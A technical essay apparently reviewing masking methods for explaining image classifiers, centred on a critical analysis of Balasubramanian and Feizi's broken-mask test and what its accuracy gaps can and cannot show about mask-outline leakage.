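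An isolated 16 × 16 square is only one or two positions wide by the end of the opening layers, and it can disappear entirely in later layers. Success on scattered squares is therefore weak evidence about object masks. Layer masking's advantage over grey was also much smaller when Balasubramanian and Feizi hid irregular regions, produced by the segmentation algorithms SLIC and Quickshift, in random order. The area under the curve rose from 0.418 with grey to 0.542 with layer masking on SLIC regions, and from 0.463 to 0.551 on Quickshift regions. For DenseNet, another convolutional network, grey and layer masking tied at 0.456 on Quickshift regions.

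An ablation, which switches off one part of a method at a time, shows how much the edge of the hole matters. These figures average over several ways of dividing the image and several orders of removal:

| Treatment of the hole | Area under the accuracy curve |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.388 |
| Grey | 0.440 |
| Layer masking with zeros as padding | 0.450 |
| Layer masking in the first two residual blocks only | 0.510 |
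| Full layer masking | 0.560 |

The method did barely better than grey paint when it used zeros instead of neighbour padding. Partial convolution, an older inpainting technique, did even worse. Its area on random squares was 0.192, close to the figure for black paint. It scales up the outputs at the edge of a hole to make up for the missing inputs, which also amplifies the false edges.

The network responds strongly to the border of a hole, and neighbour padding weakens that response. How much remains has to be measured separately from overall accuracy, because a leaking outline can raise accuracy too. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this with the broken mask and found less dependence on the outline with neighbour padding than with black or grey fill.

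### Missing tokens have positions

Token dropping uses no padding. A vision transformer adds a position code to each token, and Jain and colleagues remove the hidden tokens after this step, so the remaining tokens keep their original codes. Self-attention then takes weighted averages over only the remaining tokens.

Dropping the hidden tokens makes a transformer insensitive to fill colour, because there is no fill. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that it also makes the transformer completely insensitive to the mask's shape, but the position codes of the remaining tokens show exactly which squares are missing. In the terms of Rong and colleagues, token dropping is invertible, meaning that the remaining tokens are enough to recover both the visible squares and the mask, down to the size of a token. A transformer trained on images with object-shaped gaps could therefore learn to predict the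 class from the gaps.

A frozen transformer that was trained on complete images was not rewarded for learning this. When tokens are removed, nothing in its input represents the gap, whereas black paint adds a dark shape that its filters may already recognise. Removing a block of tokens still changes the mix of position codes in every average, which may shift the class scores. The experiments of Jain and colleagues do not show whether the scores shift towards the hidden object's class. One could test this by giving every remaining token the same blank content, keeping the position codes, and checking whether dropping tokens in the shape of an airliner raises the score for "airliner".

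The token grid makes small outlines coarser. Jain and colleagues drop a token if the mask touches any part of its square, so with tokens of 16 × 16 pixels, a pair of sunglasses 100 pixels wide and 30 high becomes a rough bar about seven tokens by three, probably without the notch for the nose. The outline of an airliner that fills most of the frame would still show its wings. Dropping whole tokens also removes some of the surroundings, so it can't hide the sunglasses without hiding part of the nose.

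Removing one token at a time doesn't leave an outline of the object, and the gap has the same shape at every position, as with Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed each of an image's 196 tokens in turn, recorded the fall in the probability of the correct class, and compared tokens inside and outside the object's bounding box. For ping-pong balls and hockey pucks, which can be tiny in the image, the most influential token was often outside the box. But removing single tokens cannot show what happens when the whole object disappears. If either lens is enough to identify sunglasses, removing one token from one lens may barely change the probability.

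### Training on grey patches

Another remedy is to get the network used to holes. Many training recipes alter photographs at random, and some of these alterations leave grey areas. Networks trained this way cope much better with grey squares, as Balasubramanian and Feizi's results for random 16 × 16 patches show:

| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
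| ResNet-50, trained with grey areas | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| MobileNet-v3, trained with grey areas | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet, trained with grey areas | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |

All three networks trained with grey areas did better with a grey fill than with layer masking, but MobileNet and EfficientNet did badly with a black fill. They seem to have learned something closer to ignoring grey than to ignoring hidden pixels in general. The ResNet-50 tolerated both colours, possibly because its training recipe differed in other ways.

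Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a random half of the squares blacked out in each image. This made its predictions much more stable when squares were missing, and LIME's rankings could again beat random ones in the deletion test. Retraining the vision transformer with dropped tokens hardly changed it.

Although training on random squares doesn't teach a network to infer the class from a mask's shape, it also doesn't teach it to ignore an object's outline. A network can learn to ignore grey squares and still respond to a grey silhouette of a pair of sunglasses, because it never trained on an image where that response led to an error. Balasubramanian and Feizi found signs that the retrained ResNet-50 still relied on the outline for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths.

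### Correcting the output

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the image and the network alone and correct the class scores afterwards. Their method, MCal, takes the classifier's raw scores for a masked image, a list z with one number per class, and computes

R(z) = Wz + b.

The vector b raises or lowers each class's score by a fixed amount, and the matrix W lets the score of one class adjust the others. To fit them, Sridhar and colleagues black out random patches and choose W and b so that the corrected scores match the class predicted for the intact image. The fitting problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The bias grows with the share of the image that is missing, so they fit a separate correction for each removal rate and apply the one for the closest rate.

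Suppose blacking out patches of brain scans raises the "healthy" score by 2 on average. Setting b = −2 for that class and choosing W to leave the scores otherwise unchanged removes this average shift.

They tested this with a vision transformer on brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue. On the brain scans, the corrected model was more accurate than the original at every removal rate, and it kept more of its confidence when shown only the regions that LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) ranked highest. LIME also tended to give less importance to patches at the border of the scan, where a tumour is unlikely. Fine-tuning the whole network on masked images still gave the lowest bias on the brain scans, with a divergence of 0.00067. Across all eight datasets, which also included text and tables, the correction often beat both fine-tuning and changes to the architecture,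 including a transformer that ignores the hidden patches, much as in token dropping.

Such a correction is well suited to a shift towards "healthy" that appears whichever patches are missing, but not to a leak from one object's outline, because it receives only the class scores. For example, a photograph with visible sunglasses and some blacked-out patches of beach might produce the same scores as one in which the sunglasses are blacked out along their outline. If the removal rate is also the same, both photographs get the same corrected scores. Lowering the "sunglasses" score enough to cancel the leak in the second would also lower it for the real sunglasses in the first.

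Fitting the correction on object masks would not fix this and could make it worse, because the target is the classifier's prediction on the intact image, which is "sunglasses" for both photographs. When the hole's shape leads the classifier to predict "sunglasses", the output matches the target, so the fitting procedure does not penalize the leak.

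## Breaking the mask and moving its pieces to fixed positions

Balasubramanian and Feizi measured how much a mask's outline influences a classifier by changing the outline while keeping the fill the same. They cut each object mask into four pieces, moved the pieces to fixed positions in the same image, and compared accuracy before and after the move.

### The procedure

The test uses ImageNet photographs with object masks from Pixel ImageNet, a set of segmentation masks for that dataset. Photographs and masks measure 224 × 224 pixels. For a given network, the steps are:

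1. Keep the photographs that the network classifies correctly when nothing is hidden.
2. Hide the relevant object, or all of them if there are several, with an object mask, and measure accuracy.
3. Cut the mask along its two midlines into four quadrants of 112 × 112 pixels, and send each quadrant to the opposite corner.
4. Go back to the intact photograph, hide the pixels under the broken mask, and measure accuracy again.

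They took both measurements with black paint, grey paint and layer masking. Only the mask moves, not the photograph, so the broken mask covers different pixels than the object mask did, and some or all of the object becomes visible again.

Step 1 sets the starting accuracy at 100% for all three methods, because layer masking doesn't change a network's computations when nothing is hidden. Accuracy after masking is then the share of these correct predictions that remain correct. Step 1 also gives each network its own set of photographs, so accuracies are not strictly comparable between networks.

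The accuracy gap of a masking method is its accuracy with the broken mask minus its accuracy with the object mask. In an invented example with 1,000 photographs, a network gets 400 right under object masks and 600 under broken ones with black paint, a gap of 20 percentage points. With layer masking, it gets 250 right under object masks and 750 under broken ones, a gap of 50 points. Balasubramanian and Feizi's reasoning would imply that the outline influences the predictions less with layer masking.

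### Why they measured accuracy twice

The aim is to isolate the effect of the outline from those of lost content and fill.

With object masks, black, grey and layer masking all remove the same pixels, so a difference between the methods can come from how they colour the hole but not from lost content. The second measurement, which uses the broken mask, is meant to control for the effect of colour. The broken mask has the same area as the object mask, so Balasubramanian and Feizi expect the fill to lower accuracy by about the same amount in both cases. They also expect the broken outline to carry little useful information. The difference between the two accuracies should then reflect the outline of the object mask.

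They expect that outline to help the classifier, which would raise accuracy in the first measurement and shrink the gap. They therefore take a larger gap to mean that the outline affects the predictions less.

If both masks hid the object, an outline that helped the classifier would make accuracy higher with the object mask, and the gap would be negative. Few of the published gaps are negative, presumably mainly because the broken mask uncovers the object. The argument that content is held constant applies when comparing masking methods that use the same mask, but not when comparing the two masks. A single gap is therefore weak evidence about the outline unless it is compared with another method's gap.

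### A shift by half the frame

The paper describes the move as "sending them to the opposite corners" and doesn't mention turning or flipping the pieces. This most naturally means that the upper left quadrant swaps with the lower right, and the upper right with the lower left, each keeping its orientation.

This is the same as shifting the whole mask by 112 pixels down and 112 pixels to the right, with whatever leaves the frame on one side re-entering on the other. To see why, number the rows from 0 to 223. A pixel in the upper half, in row i, moves to row i + 112. A pixel in the lower half would move past row 223, so it re-enters at the top and ends up in row i − 112. Columns work the same way. If M is the object mask, the broken mask B is

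B[i, j] = M[(i + 112) mod 224, (j + 112) mod 224],

where "mod 224" means that the count starts again from 0 after 223. Most numerical software can do this in one line with a circular shift. Doing it twice moves everything by 224 pixels, which restores the original mask.

On a 4 × 4 grid, where half the frame is two cells, a central object mask breaks up like this:

```
object mask      broken mask

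.  .  .  .       #  .  .  #
.  #  #  .       .  .  .  .
.  #  #  .       .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .       #  .  .  #
```

The shift moves each masked pixel to a separate position, so the control covers exactly the same area as the original mask. The length of the mask's edge inside the image also stays the same for nearly any object that doesn't touch the frame. Cutting the mask along the midlines creates new straight sides, but the shift puts them on the border of the image, where they don't meet any visible pixels. If the left edge of the image were joined to the right and the top to the bottom, the broken mask would be the original shape in a new place. Matching the edge length matters because false edges cause a large part of the disturbance to a convolutional network.

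The shift also preserves the information in the mask, because anyone who knows the rule can put the pieces back. In the terms of Rong and colleagues, a set of broken masks therefore has the same mutual information with the class as the original object masks. A network trained on broken masks could learn to recognise sunglasses from their displaced halves. It is therefore reasonable to expect the broken outline to carry little useful signal only for a frozen classifier, which has not been trained on such masks. The control would fail if the classifier were retrained on images masked this way.

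### How much of the object reappears

The broken mask covers a pixel of the object only if the object also covers the pixel 112 rows and 112 columns away. An object at most 112 pixels tall has no two pixels 112 rows apart, so the broken mask leaves the whole object visible, whatever its width, shape or position. The same holds for an object at most 112 pixels wide.

For example, a square object 100 pixels on each side in the centre of the frame occupies rows and columns 62 to 161. The object mask breaks into four squares of 50 × 50 pixels, which move to the corners of the image and occupy rows and columns 0 to 49 and 174 to 223. None of them touches the object, so all of it is visible.

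A central square object, 160 pixels wide, occupies rows and columns 32 to 191. Its mask breaks into four squares of 80 × 80 pixels, one in each corner of the image, which span rows and columns 0 to 79 and 144 to 223. Each square covers a 48 × 48 corner of the object, so together they hide 4 × 48² = 9,216 of its 25,600 pixels, or 36%. The other 64% stays visible as a cross with arms 64 pixels wide.

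For a central square with sides of s pixels, where s is between 112 and 224, the visible share is

1 − (2 − 224/s)².

| Side of central square | Share of image | Object visible under broken mask | Surroundings visible under broken mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 100% | 75% |
| 112 | 25% | 100% | 67% |
| 160 | 51% | 64% | 33% |
| 200 | 80% | 23% | 11% |

The object mask hides the whole object and leaves all of the surroundings visible. The broken mask has the same area, so for each object pixel it uncovers, it covers one pixel of the surroundings.

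Many objects with a recognisable outline are narrow in at least one direction. Suppose the sunglasses in the beach photograph are 100 pixels wide and 30 high, and sit on the vertical midline a little above the centre. They lie entirely in the upper half, so the cut goes through the bridge of the nose and splits the mask into two pieces, each shaped like a single lens. One piece moves to the lower left edge of the picture and the other to the lower right, leaving the sunglasses fully visible on the person's face. A central obelisk 200 pixels tall and 50 wide also becomes fully visible, between dark strips 25 pixels wide along the left and right edges.

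However, if an object covers more than half of the frame, the broken mask does too, and little of either the object or its background remains visible. For example, a round pizza that just touches all four sides covers 79% of the image, so the object mask leaves only the table around it visible. The broken mask consists of quarter discs centred on the corners of the image, which leave a four-pointed star in the middle, 21% of the image. The star shows about 27% of the pizza and none of the table.

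Several objects in one photograph can also interfere with this method. If two sheep stand half a frame apart both horizontally and vertically, the mask piece moved off one can land on the other.

### Objects that move without breaking

The cuts always run along the midlines of the image, wherever the object is. An object usually breaks into three or four pieces if it crosses both midlines and into two if it crosses only one. An object inside one quadrant moves without breaking.

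For example, if a tennis ball 60 pixels across is in the middle of the upper left quadrant, in rows and columns 26 to 85, the shift moves its mask to rows and columns 138 to 197. In the "broken" condition, the real ball is visible in the upper left and a black disc of the same size and shape sits in the lower right, so the control has moved the outline without changing it.

Whether this matters depends on how strongly the classifier responds to a silhouette on its own. A classifier is presumably less likely to mistake a sunglasses-shaped hole for sunglasses in the sand than on a face, but the surroundings may not be essential. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* used a search procedure to tune plain shapes to a class, then gave them to the classifier with no photograph around them. In another experiment, the search adjusted only the outline of a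 patch of fixed colour, and the patch hid a person from object detectors. Both experiments used shapes selected for their effect, so an ordinary ball-shaped hole could have a much weaker one.

In most such photographs, moving the outline probably makes little difference to accuracy, since the object is back in view and the classifier is already known to recognise it. But these photographs can't provide the uninformative outline that the reasoning requires. Before running any classifier, a researcher can find them by counting the quadrants each mask occupies, and can also calculate from the masks what share of each object will reappear. Balasubramanian and Feizi report neither figure for Pixel ImageNet, so it is unclear how many of their masks were actually broken into pieces.

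### New edges in the middle of the picture

Where an object touches the frame, its mask has no visible edge because the image ends there. The shift moves this side of the mask to a midline of the image, where it becomes a straight edge against visible pixels.

Suppose a T-shirt fills a rectangle 160 pixels wide and 140 high that is centred horizontally and runs off the bottom of the picture, as clothes in photographs often do. The object mask has 440 pixels of edge inside the image, with 160 along the top and 140 down each side. Breaking the mask adds 160 pixels of horizontal edge at mid-height, in two 80-pixel stretches that run inward from the left and right sides of the picture. About three quarters of the shirt is visible between and below the four black rectangles, but the total edge length has grown from 440 to 600 pixels.

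If an object touches two opposite sides of the frame at matching points, as a lamp post running from top to bottom might, the two ends of its mask meet at the midline and no new edge appears.

For objects that run off the frame, the fill may do more harm in the broken condition than in the original one, even though it covers the same area. The outline of the broken mask could also suggest classes of its own through large rectangular pieces and long straight edges, much as scattered black squares suggested a crossword puzzle.

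### Results for ResNet-50

For the ordinary ResNet-50, averaged over all classes, layer masking had the lowest accuracy of the three methods with object masks and the highest with broken masks, so its accuracy gap was the largest. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that layer masking relies least on mask shape.

Layer masking's change of rank is better evidence than either accuracy alone. It came last when the hole had the object's outline and first when the hole usually didn't, as expected if black and grey holes revealed the class and layer masking mostly prevented this. If layer masking had merely damaged the network more or less than paint does, it should have kept the same rank both times. The average doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the outline, because layer masking's better tolerance of holes also raises its accuracy with broken masks.

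The paper also shows results for individual classes, chosen because layer masking's gap there was much larger or much smaller than the gaps for black and grey paint. These classes show how far the effect can go in either direction and are not typical. The paper's text doesn't give the number of photographs per class. If a class had 25, for example, one changed prediction would move its accuracy by four points, so choosing the most extreme classes would also tend to select some noise.

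Sunglasses and obelisks are among the classes where paint had a much smaller gap than layer masking. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to distinctive outlines and a fill close to the objects' own colours. Both objects are also usually narrow enough for the broken mask to uncover them completely. For these two classes, the test therefore comes close to comparing a silhouette with the visible object, and a small gap means that the network did nearly as well on the silhouette. The gap could also be small because black pieces elsewhere in the picture led the network to misclassify visible sunglasses. The first explanation fits the choice of classes better, because there is no obvious reason for misplaced paint to harm sunglasses and obelisks more than other classes.

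The paper's discussion of black and grey paint mentions that the gap could be negative for T-shirts. When it was, the network was right more often about a T-shirt-shaped patch than about a photograph in which paint covered other places and at least part of the shirt was usually visible. This is the most striking sign of leakage in the results. But cropping is common in this class, so the extra edges in the middle of the picture may have contributed to the negative gap by lowering accuracy with broken masks.

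A researcher who ignored this leakage would overestimate the network's reliance on whatever the object mask left visible, here the arms, neck and background.

The prairie grouse and the bee eater showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy dropping much more under paint than under layer masking. The network misclassified the brightly coloured bee eater as a kite or a vulture, much as it misclassified the prairie grouse as a black grouse. Here a researcher would underestimate how much the network relies on the surroundings, because the prediction changes even if the surroundings supported the right answer.

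These two birds don't fit well with the rule that a larger gap means less influence from the outline. Black paint produces a large gap for the prairie grouse, yet the explanation for the error is that the network responded to the outline and combined it with the wrong colour. The rule depends on the outline helping the correct class. If the outline helps a related class instead, it lowers accuracy with the object mask, which widens the gap.

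### A ResNet-50 trained with grey areas

Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the test on the ResNet-50 trained with grey areas. Layer masking no longer had a clear advantage in average accuracy, as black and grey paint did comparably or better. Layer masking's accuracy gap was still slightly larger than that of paint. Paint also still had the smaller gap for sunglasses and megaliths (large standing stones), which they interpret as continued reliance on the mask's outline. They argue that more training of this kind would not easily remove this reliance. The result is suggestive, but a small difference in the average gap is weaker evidence than the change of rank in the ordinary ResNet-50. The argument depends mostly on the class results, which come from selected classes.

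The results were different for pizza and crates, whose object masks cover most of the image and have outlines that reveal little, a disc or a rectangle. With these masks, every method had low accuracy, as expected when little except the table or the floor is left. With the broken masks, parts of the object came back into view and grey paint did best. The paper's explanation is that this network's training included a great deal of grey, so it could work around it.

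For a crate 200 pixels square in the centre of the frame, the broken mask covers 80% of the image and leaves a cross with arms only 24 pixels wide. Recognising a crate from that cross probably depends mostly on how much the covered 80% disrupts the network. A network used to grey will do better and have a larger gap than one that isn't, even if neither responds to the crate's outline. For objects this large, a difference in gaps between grey paint and layer masking is therefore poor evidence about the outline's effect.

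### Other convolutional networks

The appendix extends the test to six more networks. Layer masking again performed better than black or grey paint in four of them: Wide ResNet-50, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and DenseNet. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that accuracy with object masks was typically lower, presumably meaning lower with layer masking than with paint, as in ResNet-50.

Mostly the same classes stood out. Megaliths, obelisks and sunglasses again had distinctive outlines and colours close to the fill. Images of the prairie grouse and bee eater were again classified as related classes more often under paint than under layer masking, and so were images of the southern black widow. The spider fits the explanation less well than the birds do, because it is already black and black paint should make its silhouette more convincing. The paper also doesn't name the class predicted in its place.

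This recurrence makes it less likely that the class results for ResNet-50 were due to chance. But the confirmation isn't fully independent, because all the networks were trained on ImageNet and tested with photographs and masks from the same collection. If the sunglasses in that collection are unusually dark or well centred, every network will show the effect.

Grey paint worked better overall than layer masking for EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3, whose training also included grey areas. Layer masking could still be more helpful for some classes, such as megaliths and hammerhead sharks, but not for pizza or carbonara. The hammerhead is greyish and has a distinctive outline. Carbonara, like pizza, tends to fill the frame, and it has no particular shape.

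So layer masking's advantage in overall accuracy depends heavily on how a network was trained, while the sensitivity to certain outlines seems to persist across training recipes. Accordingly, Balasubramanian and Feizi recommend layer masking when the object has a distinctive shape and roughly the colour of the fill, or when a similarly shaped class has that colour. They see less use for it when the outline gives little information about the class and the network already handles grey fill well.

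### Newer models remain untested

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the broken-mask test. The original results cover seven architectures, all convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2019. The paper includes vision transformers in its comparison of scattered squares but not in this test.

More recent work on masking has measured other things. Sridhar and colleagues (March 2026) cite layer masking as one of the remedies that build robustness into a model's architecture, but their own image experiments black out patches rather than whole objects. Goldshmidt addresses recognisable silhouettes by comparing exact masks with boxes and a hybrid of the two, but this changes the hidden area as well as the outline.

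The test would be easy to run on a vision transformer. Many of them divide a 224 × 224 image into tokens of 16 × 16 or 14 × 14 pixels, so half the frame spans exactly seven or eight tokens, and breaking the mask moves its pieces by whole tokens. If a researcher drops every token the mask touches, the object mask and the broken mask remove the same number of tokens. Comparing the two would help show whether a frozen transformer responds to the shape of the gap.

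## What the accuracy difference measures

Balasubramanian and Feizi take a larger accuracy gap to mean that the mask's outline has less influence on the classifier. But moving the pieces of a mask changes several things at once. Writing each accuracy as a sum helps show which of these changes affect the gap.

### Two accuracies written as sums

For a given network, masking method and set of photographs, let B be the accuracy the network would have using only the pixels outside the object mask, which hides the object, if it could process those pixels with no hole and no paint. Let V be the same accuracy for the pixels outside the broken mask, which leaves the object partly or fully visible.

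A real object mask also has an outline and a fill. Let s be the accuracy that the outline adds and c_obj the accuracy that the fill costs. Then

accuracy with the object mask = B + s − c_obj.

If the broken outline adds nothing, as Balasubramanian and Feizi expect, then

accuracy with the broken mask = V − c_brk.

Layer masking doesn't paint the hole, so its c is the cost of whatever disturbance remains at the hole's edge. Subtracting the object-mask accuracy from the broken-mask accuracy gives

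accuracy gap = (V − B) − s + (c_obj − c_brk).

Their rule is based on the fact that a helpful outline raises s and shrinks the gap. But V − B, the accuracy regained when the object reappears, is usually much larger than the other terms. V is often high because the broken mask completely uncovers narrow objects and because the network classified every photograph correctly when nothing was hidden.

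A single accuracy gap can't separate V − B from s. Suppose two networks have V = 0.90 and lose no accuracy to the fill. The first classifies half of the photographs correctly from the surroundings and doesn't use the outline, so B = 0.50 and s = 0. The second classifies a fifth correctly from the surroundings, and the outline adds 0.30, so B = 0.20 and s = 0.30. Both networks score 0.50 with object masks and 0.90 with broken ones, so both have a gap of 0.40.

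### Subtracting one gap from another

Two masking methods that use the same masks leave the same pixels visible, so they share B and V. Subtracting the gap for grey paint from the gap for layer masking removes both:

difference between gaps = (s_grey − s_layer) + (c_obj − c_brk)_layer − (c_obj − c_brk)_grey.

If each method's fill lowers accuracy by the same amount in both placements, the terms for that loss are zero. The difference between gaps then equals s_grey − s_layer, which is how much more the outline helps under grey paint than under layer masking. It doesn't show how much the outline helps under either method alone. A difference of 0.20 could mean 0.20 under grey paint and none under layer masking, or 0.30 and 0.10.

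Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. To estimate the effect of a higher minimum wage, they might take the change in wages in states that raised it and subtract the change in states that did not. This works only if wages in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the raise, an assumption called parallel trends. The accuracy difference relies on the same kind of assumption: if the outline did not help the classifier, moving from broken masks to object masks would lower accuracy by the same amount under grey paint as under layer masking.

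### Four accuracies with several explanations

Suppose layer masking scores 0.20 with object masks and 0.70 with broken ones, while grey paint scores 0.30 and 0.60. The gaps are 0.50 for layer masking and 0.30 for grey paint, so they differ by 0.20.

Assume for now that layer masking works perfectly, with s = 0 and c = 0. Then B = 0.20 and V = 0.70. Grey paint's 0.60 with broken masks implies c_brk = 0.10. Its 0.30 with object masks implies 0.30 = 0.20 + s − c_obj, or

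s = 0.10 + c_obj.

There are no more measurements to determine c_obj, so several explanations fit exactly:

| c_obj | c_brk | s | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Grey does equal harm in both placements, and the outline more than makes up for it |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Grey does no harm where the object was, and the outline helps somewhat |
| −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | Grey resembles the object and helps by itself, and the outline adds nothing |

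The equal-cost assumption picks s = 0.20, but the four accuracies fit the other explanations just as well.

The accuracy difference can be negative because a fill can favour the right class without any help from an outline. For example, Sridhar and colleagues found that black patches on brain scans shifted the classifier towards "healthy", which is the right answer when the scan is healthy. A grey fill might similarly favour "obelisk" in a photograph of a city square, whatever the shape of the patch.

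More often, the classifier probably uses colour and outline together. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes a test of VGG-19, a convolutional network, on 40 plain silhouettes. The right class was among the network's top five answers for 20 of them in black on a white background, but for only 9 in red on white and 7 in white on black. It recognised a black cannon but not a red one, for which "fire engine" was among the top five. So s measures how much an outline helps in a particular colour, and can change with that colour.

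The example also assumes that layer masking is perfect. If layer masking lowers accuracy by 0.10 with object masks and has no effect with broken ones, B is 0.30 instead of 0.20. Grey paint's 0.30 with object masks can then be explained without the outline, provided that grey doesn't lower accuracy there.

### How unequal the fill costs could be

The equal area and usually equal edge length of the two masks are good reasons to expect the grey paint itself to lower accuracy by similar amounts, but they don't guarantee it. Balasubramanian and Feizi's other results show that how much grey paint lowers accuracy depends heavily on where it goes.

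One estimate of the accuracy lost to grey paint is layer masking's average accuracy over all amounts of hiding, minus grey paint's. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the difference was 0.337 when 16 × 16 squares were hidden in random order, 0.110 when the most salient squares were hidden first, and 0.088 with random Quickshift regions. Part of this variation may come from outlines that help or mislead the network, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the grey fill. Scattered squares also differ from an object mask far more than a broken mask does.

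*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias* (2026) reports that masking random regions sometimes lowered accuracy much more on a 56 × 56 grid than on a 16 × 16 one, and interprets this as a sign that finer masking makes images less like the training data.

A researcher who doubts the equal-cost assumption can ask how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the economic method, describes sensitivity analyses of this kind for parallel trends. In the example above,

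s = 0.20 + (c_obj − c_brk).

If the accuracy lost to grey paint differs by at most 0.05 between object masks and broken masks, s lies between 0.15 and 0.25. For s to be zero, the loss would have to be 0.20 smaller with object masks than with broken ones. Grey paint lowers accuracy by only 0.10 with broken masks, so it would have to raise accuracy by 0.10 when it covers the object.

If that seems implausible for the objects in question, c_obj is at least zero and s is at least 0.10. Even without the outline's help, accuracy can't fall below zero, so the fill can lower accuracy by at most B, which is 0.20 here, and s is at most 0.30. A range of 0.10 to 0.30 is less precise than a single estimate of 0.20, but it depends on a weaker assumption.

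### Cues that survive the break

Another assumption of the model is that a broken outline gives no help. The silhouette study gives some reason to doubt this. In another of the study's experiments, the researchers rearranged the parts of six black silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. The right class stayed among the network's top five answers for five of the six. The exception was a shirt, for which the top five included "sweatshirt". People who saw the images for one second named 97% of the intact silhouettes but only 23% of the rearranged ones.

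In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) conclude from this work that such networks respond to local features of a contour but seem to have no access to the overall shape. If so, cutting a mask into quarters may leave much of the useful contour in place; for example, the curve of a single lens might still suggest sunglasses.

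Let s_brk be the accuracy that the broken mask's outline adds. The gap then contains −(s − s_brk) instead of −s, so it reflects only the added accuracy that is lost when the mask is broken. Suppose the outline under grey paint adds 0.30 with the object mask and 0.10 with the broken one, while layer masking blocks both effects. If the fills lower accuracy equally, the gaps for the two methods differ by 0.20, which understates the outline's effect by a third.

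A leftover cue may matter less in the actual test than in the silhouette experiment, because the network usually classifies the photograph correctly once the whole object is back in view. Rearranging the parts also had some effect on VGG-19, which on average assigned the correct class 2.26 times as much probability for the intact silhouettes as for the rearranged ones. Six images, scored by the top five answers, are also a small sample.

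### Effects that cancel

The average of s over classes can be near zero even when the outline strongly affects accuracy. Suppose half of the photographs show sunglasses, and a painted outline raises accuracy on them by 0.30. The other half show a bird that the network mistakes for a related species because of the outline, which lowers accuracy by 0.30. The average s is then zero. The published results include both classes where the outline raises accuracy and classes where it lowers accuracy.

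Changes can also cancel out within a class. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a fall in accuracy into harmful flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, and corrections, where a wrong answer becomes right. The fall is the harmful flips minus the corrections, so it can be small even when many answers change in both directions.

The same subtraction can compare two masking methods. Suppose that, on 100 photographs under object masks, the classifier gets 30 right with grey paint and 20 right with layer masking. If all 20 are among the 30, it gets 10 right only with grey paint and none only with layer masking. If the two groups don't overlap, it gets 30 right only with grey paint and 20 only with layer masking. The accuracies are the same in both cases, but the choice of method changes whether the classifier is right on 10 photographs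 in the first case and 50 in the second.

Keeping the result for every photograph lets a researcher tell these cases apart. The photographs classified correctly only when painted over are also the natural place to look for mask outlines that reveal the class. The probabilities are worth keeping too, because the network's confidence can drop sharply while its prediction stays correct, a change that accuracy doesn't measure.

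### Photographs the network already gets right

Leaving out the photographs that the network misclassifies when nothing is hidden makes sense, because hiding parts of them cannot turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. But this selection affects every term in the model.

Suppose a network classifies 760 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and a change to the images flips some borderline predictions. The network now misclassifies 38 of the 760 and correctly classifies 38 of the other 240. Accuracy over all 1,000 stays at 0.76, but accuracy over the original 760 drops from 1 to 0.95. Testing only on images the network originally classified correctly therefore makes any fill look more harmful than it is. This bias cancels in the difference between gaps only if it differs between the two placements by the same amount, possibly zero, under each method.

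Selection also favours photographs with typical objects and helpful surroundings, which are easier to classify, so V and B are probably higher than they would be for a random sample. It excludes any sunglasses that the network misses in the intact photograph but would recognise as a black silhouette. Reporting results for all photographs as well would show how much the selection matters.

### When accuracy is close to zero

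With a thousand classes, accuracy is often close to zero once the object is gone, so a fill can't lower it much further. The assumption that a fill lowers accuracy equally with object masks and broken masks then fails. Suppose layer masking scores 0.05 with object masks and 0.70 with broken masks, while grey paint scores 0.05 and 0.50. The difference between gaps is again 0.20. If layer masking is perfect, grey paint lowers accuracy by 0.20 with broken masks. An equal reduction with object masks would mean that grey paint, without help from the outline, scores 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, which is impossible. The reduction there is at most 0.05, and so is s.

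The assumption of equal accuracy losses can be checked by subtracting layer masking's lead with broken masks from its accuracy with object masks. If the result is negative, the assumption is false. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) uses a similar check on American wage data. For 2007 to 2015, assuming parallel trends at every wage level implied a negative number of workers earning between about 5 and 7 dollars an hour. Passing such a check doesn't prove the assumption. The central example passes, with a result of 0.10, but still has several explanations.

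When object masks are used, two methods can also appear to tie only because both score near zero. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, warn against basing an argument on such a tie, because small differences are very hard to detect when performance is extremely low.

### Equal gaps that are unequal on another scale

Wagenmakers and colleagues treat such floor effects as one case of a more general problem: the size of a difference depends on the scale used to measure it. In their example of a 100 km drive, going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

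Accuracy gaps behave in the same way. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.05 to 0.45 under one masking method and from 0.25 to 0.65 under another. Both gaps are 0.40. Log-odds are a common alternative scale for proportions, defined for an accuracy p as

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

On the log-odds scale, the rise from 0.05 to 0.45 is 2.74 and the rise from 0.25 to 0.65 is 1.72. Breaking the mask therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 15.5 under the first method and 5.6 under the second. The two rises are equal in accuracy, at 0.40 each, but differ widely in log-odds.

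Neither scale is more correct than the other. A masked photograph counts as correct if the right class has the highest score, so accuracy depends on how many photographs are close to switching between correct and incorrect. The same shift in scores can therefore change many predictions in one condition and few in another.

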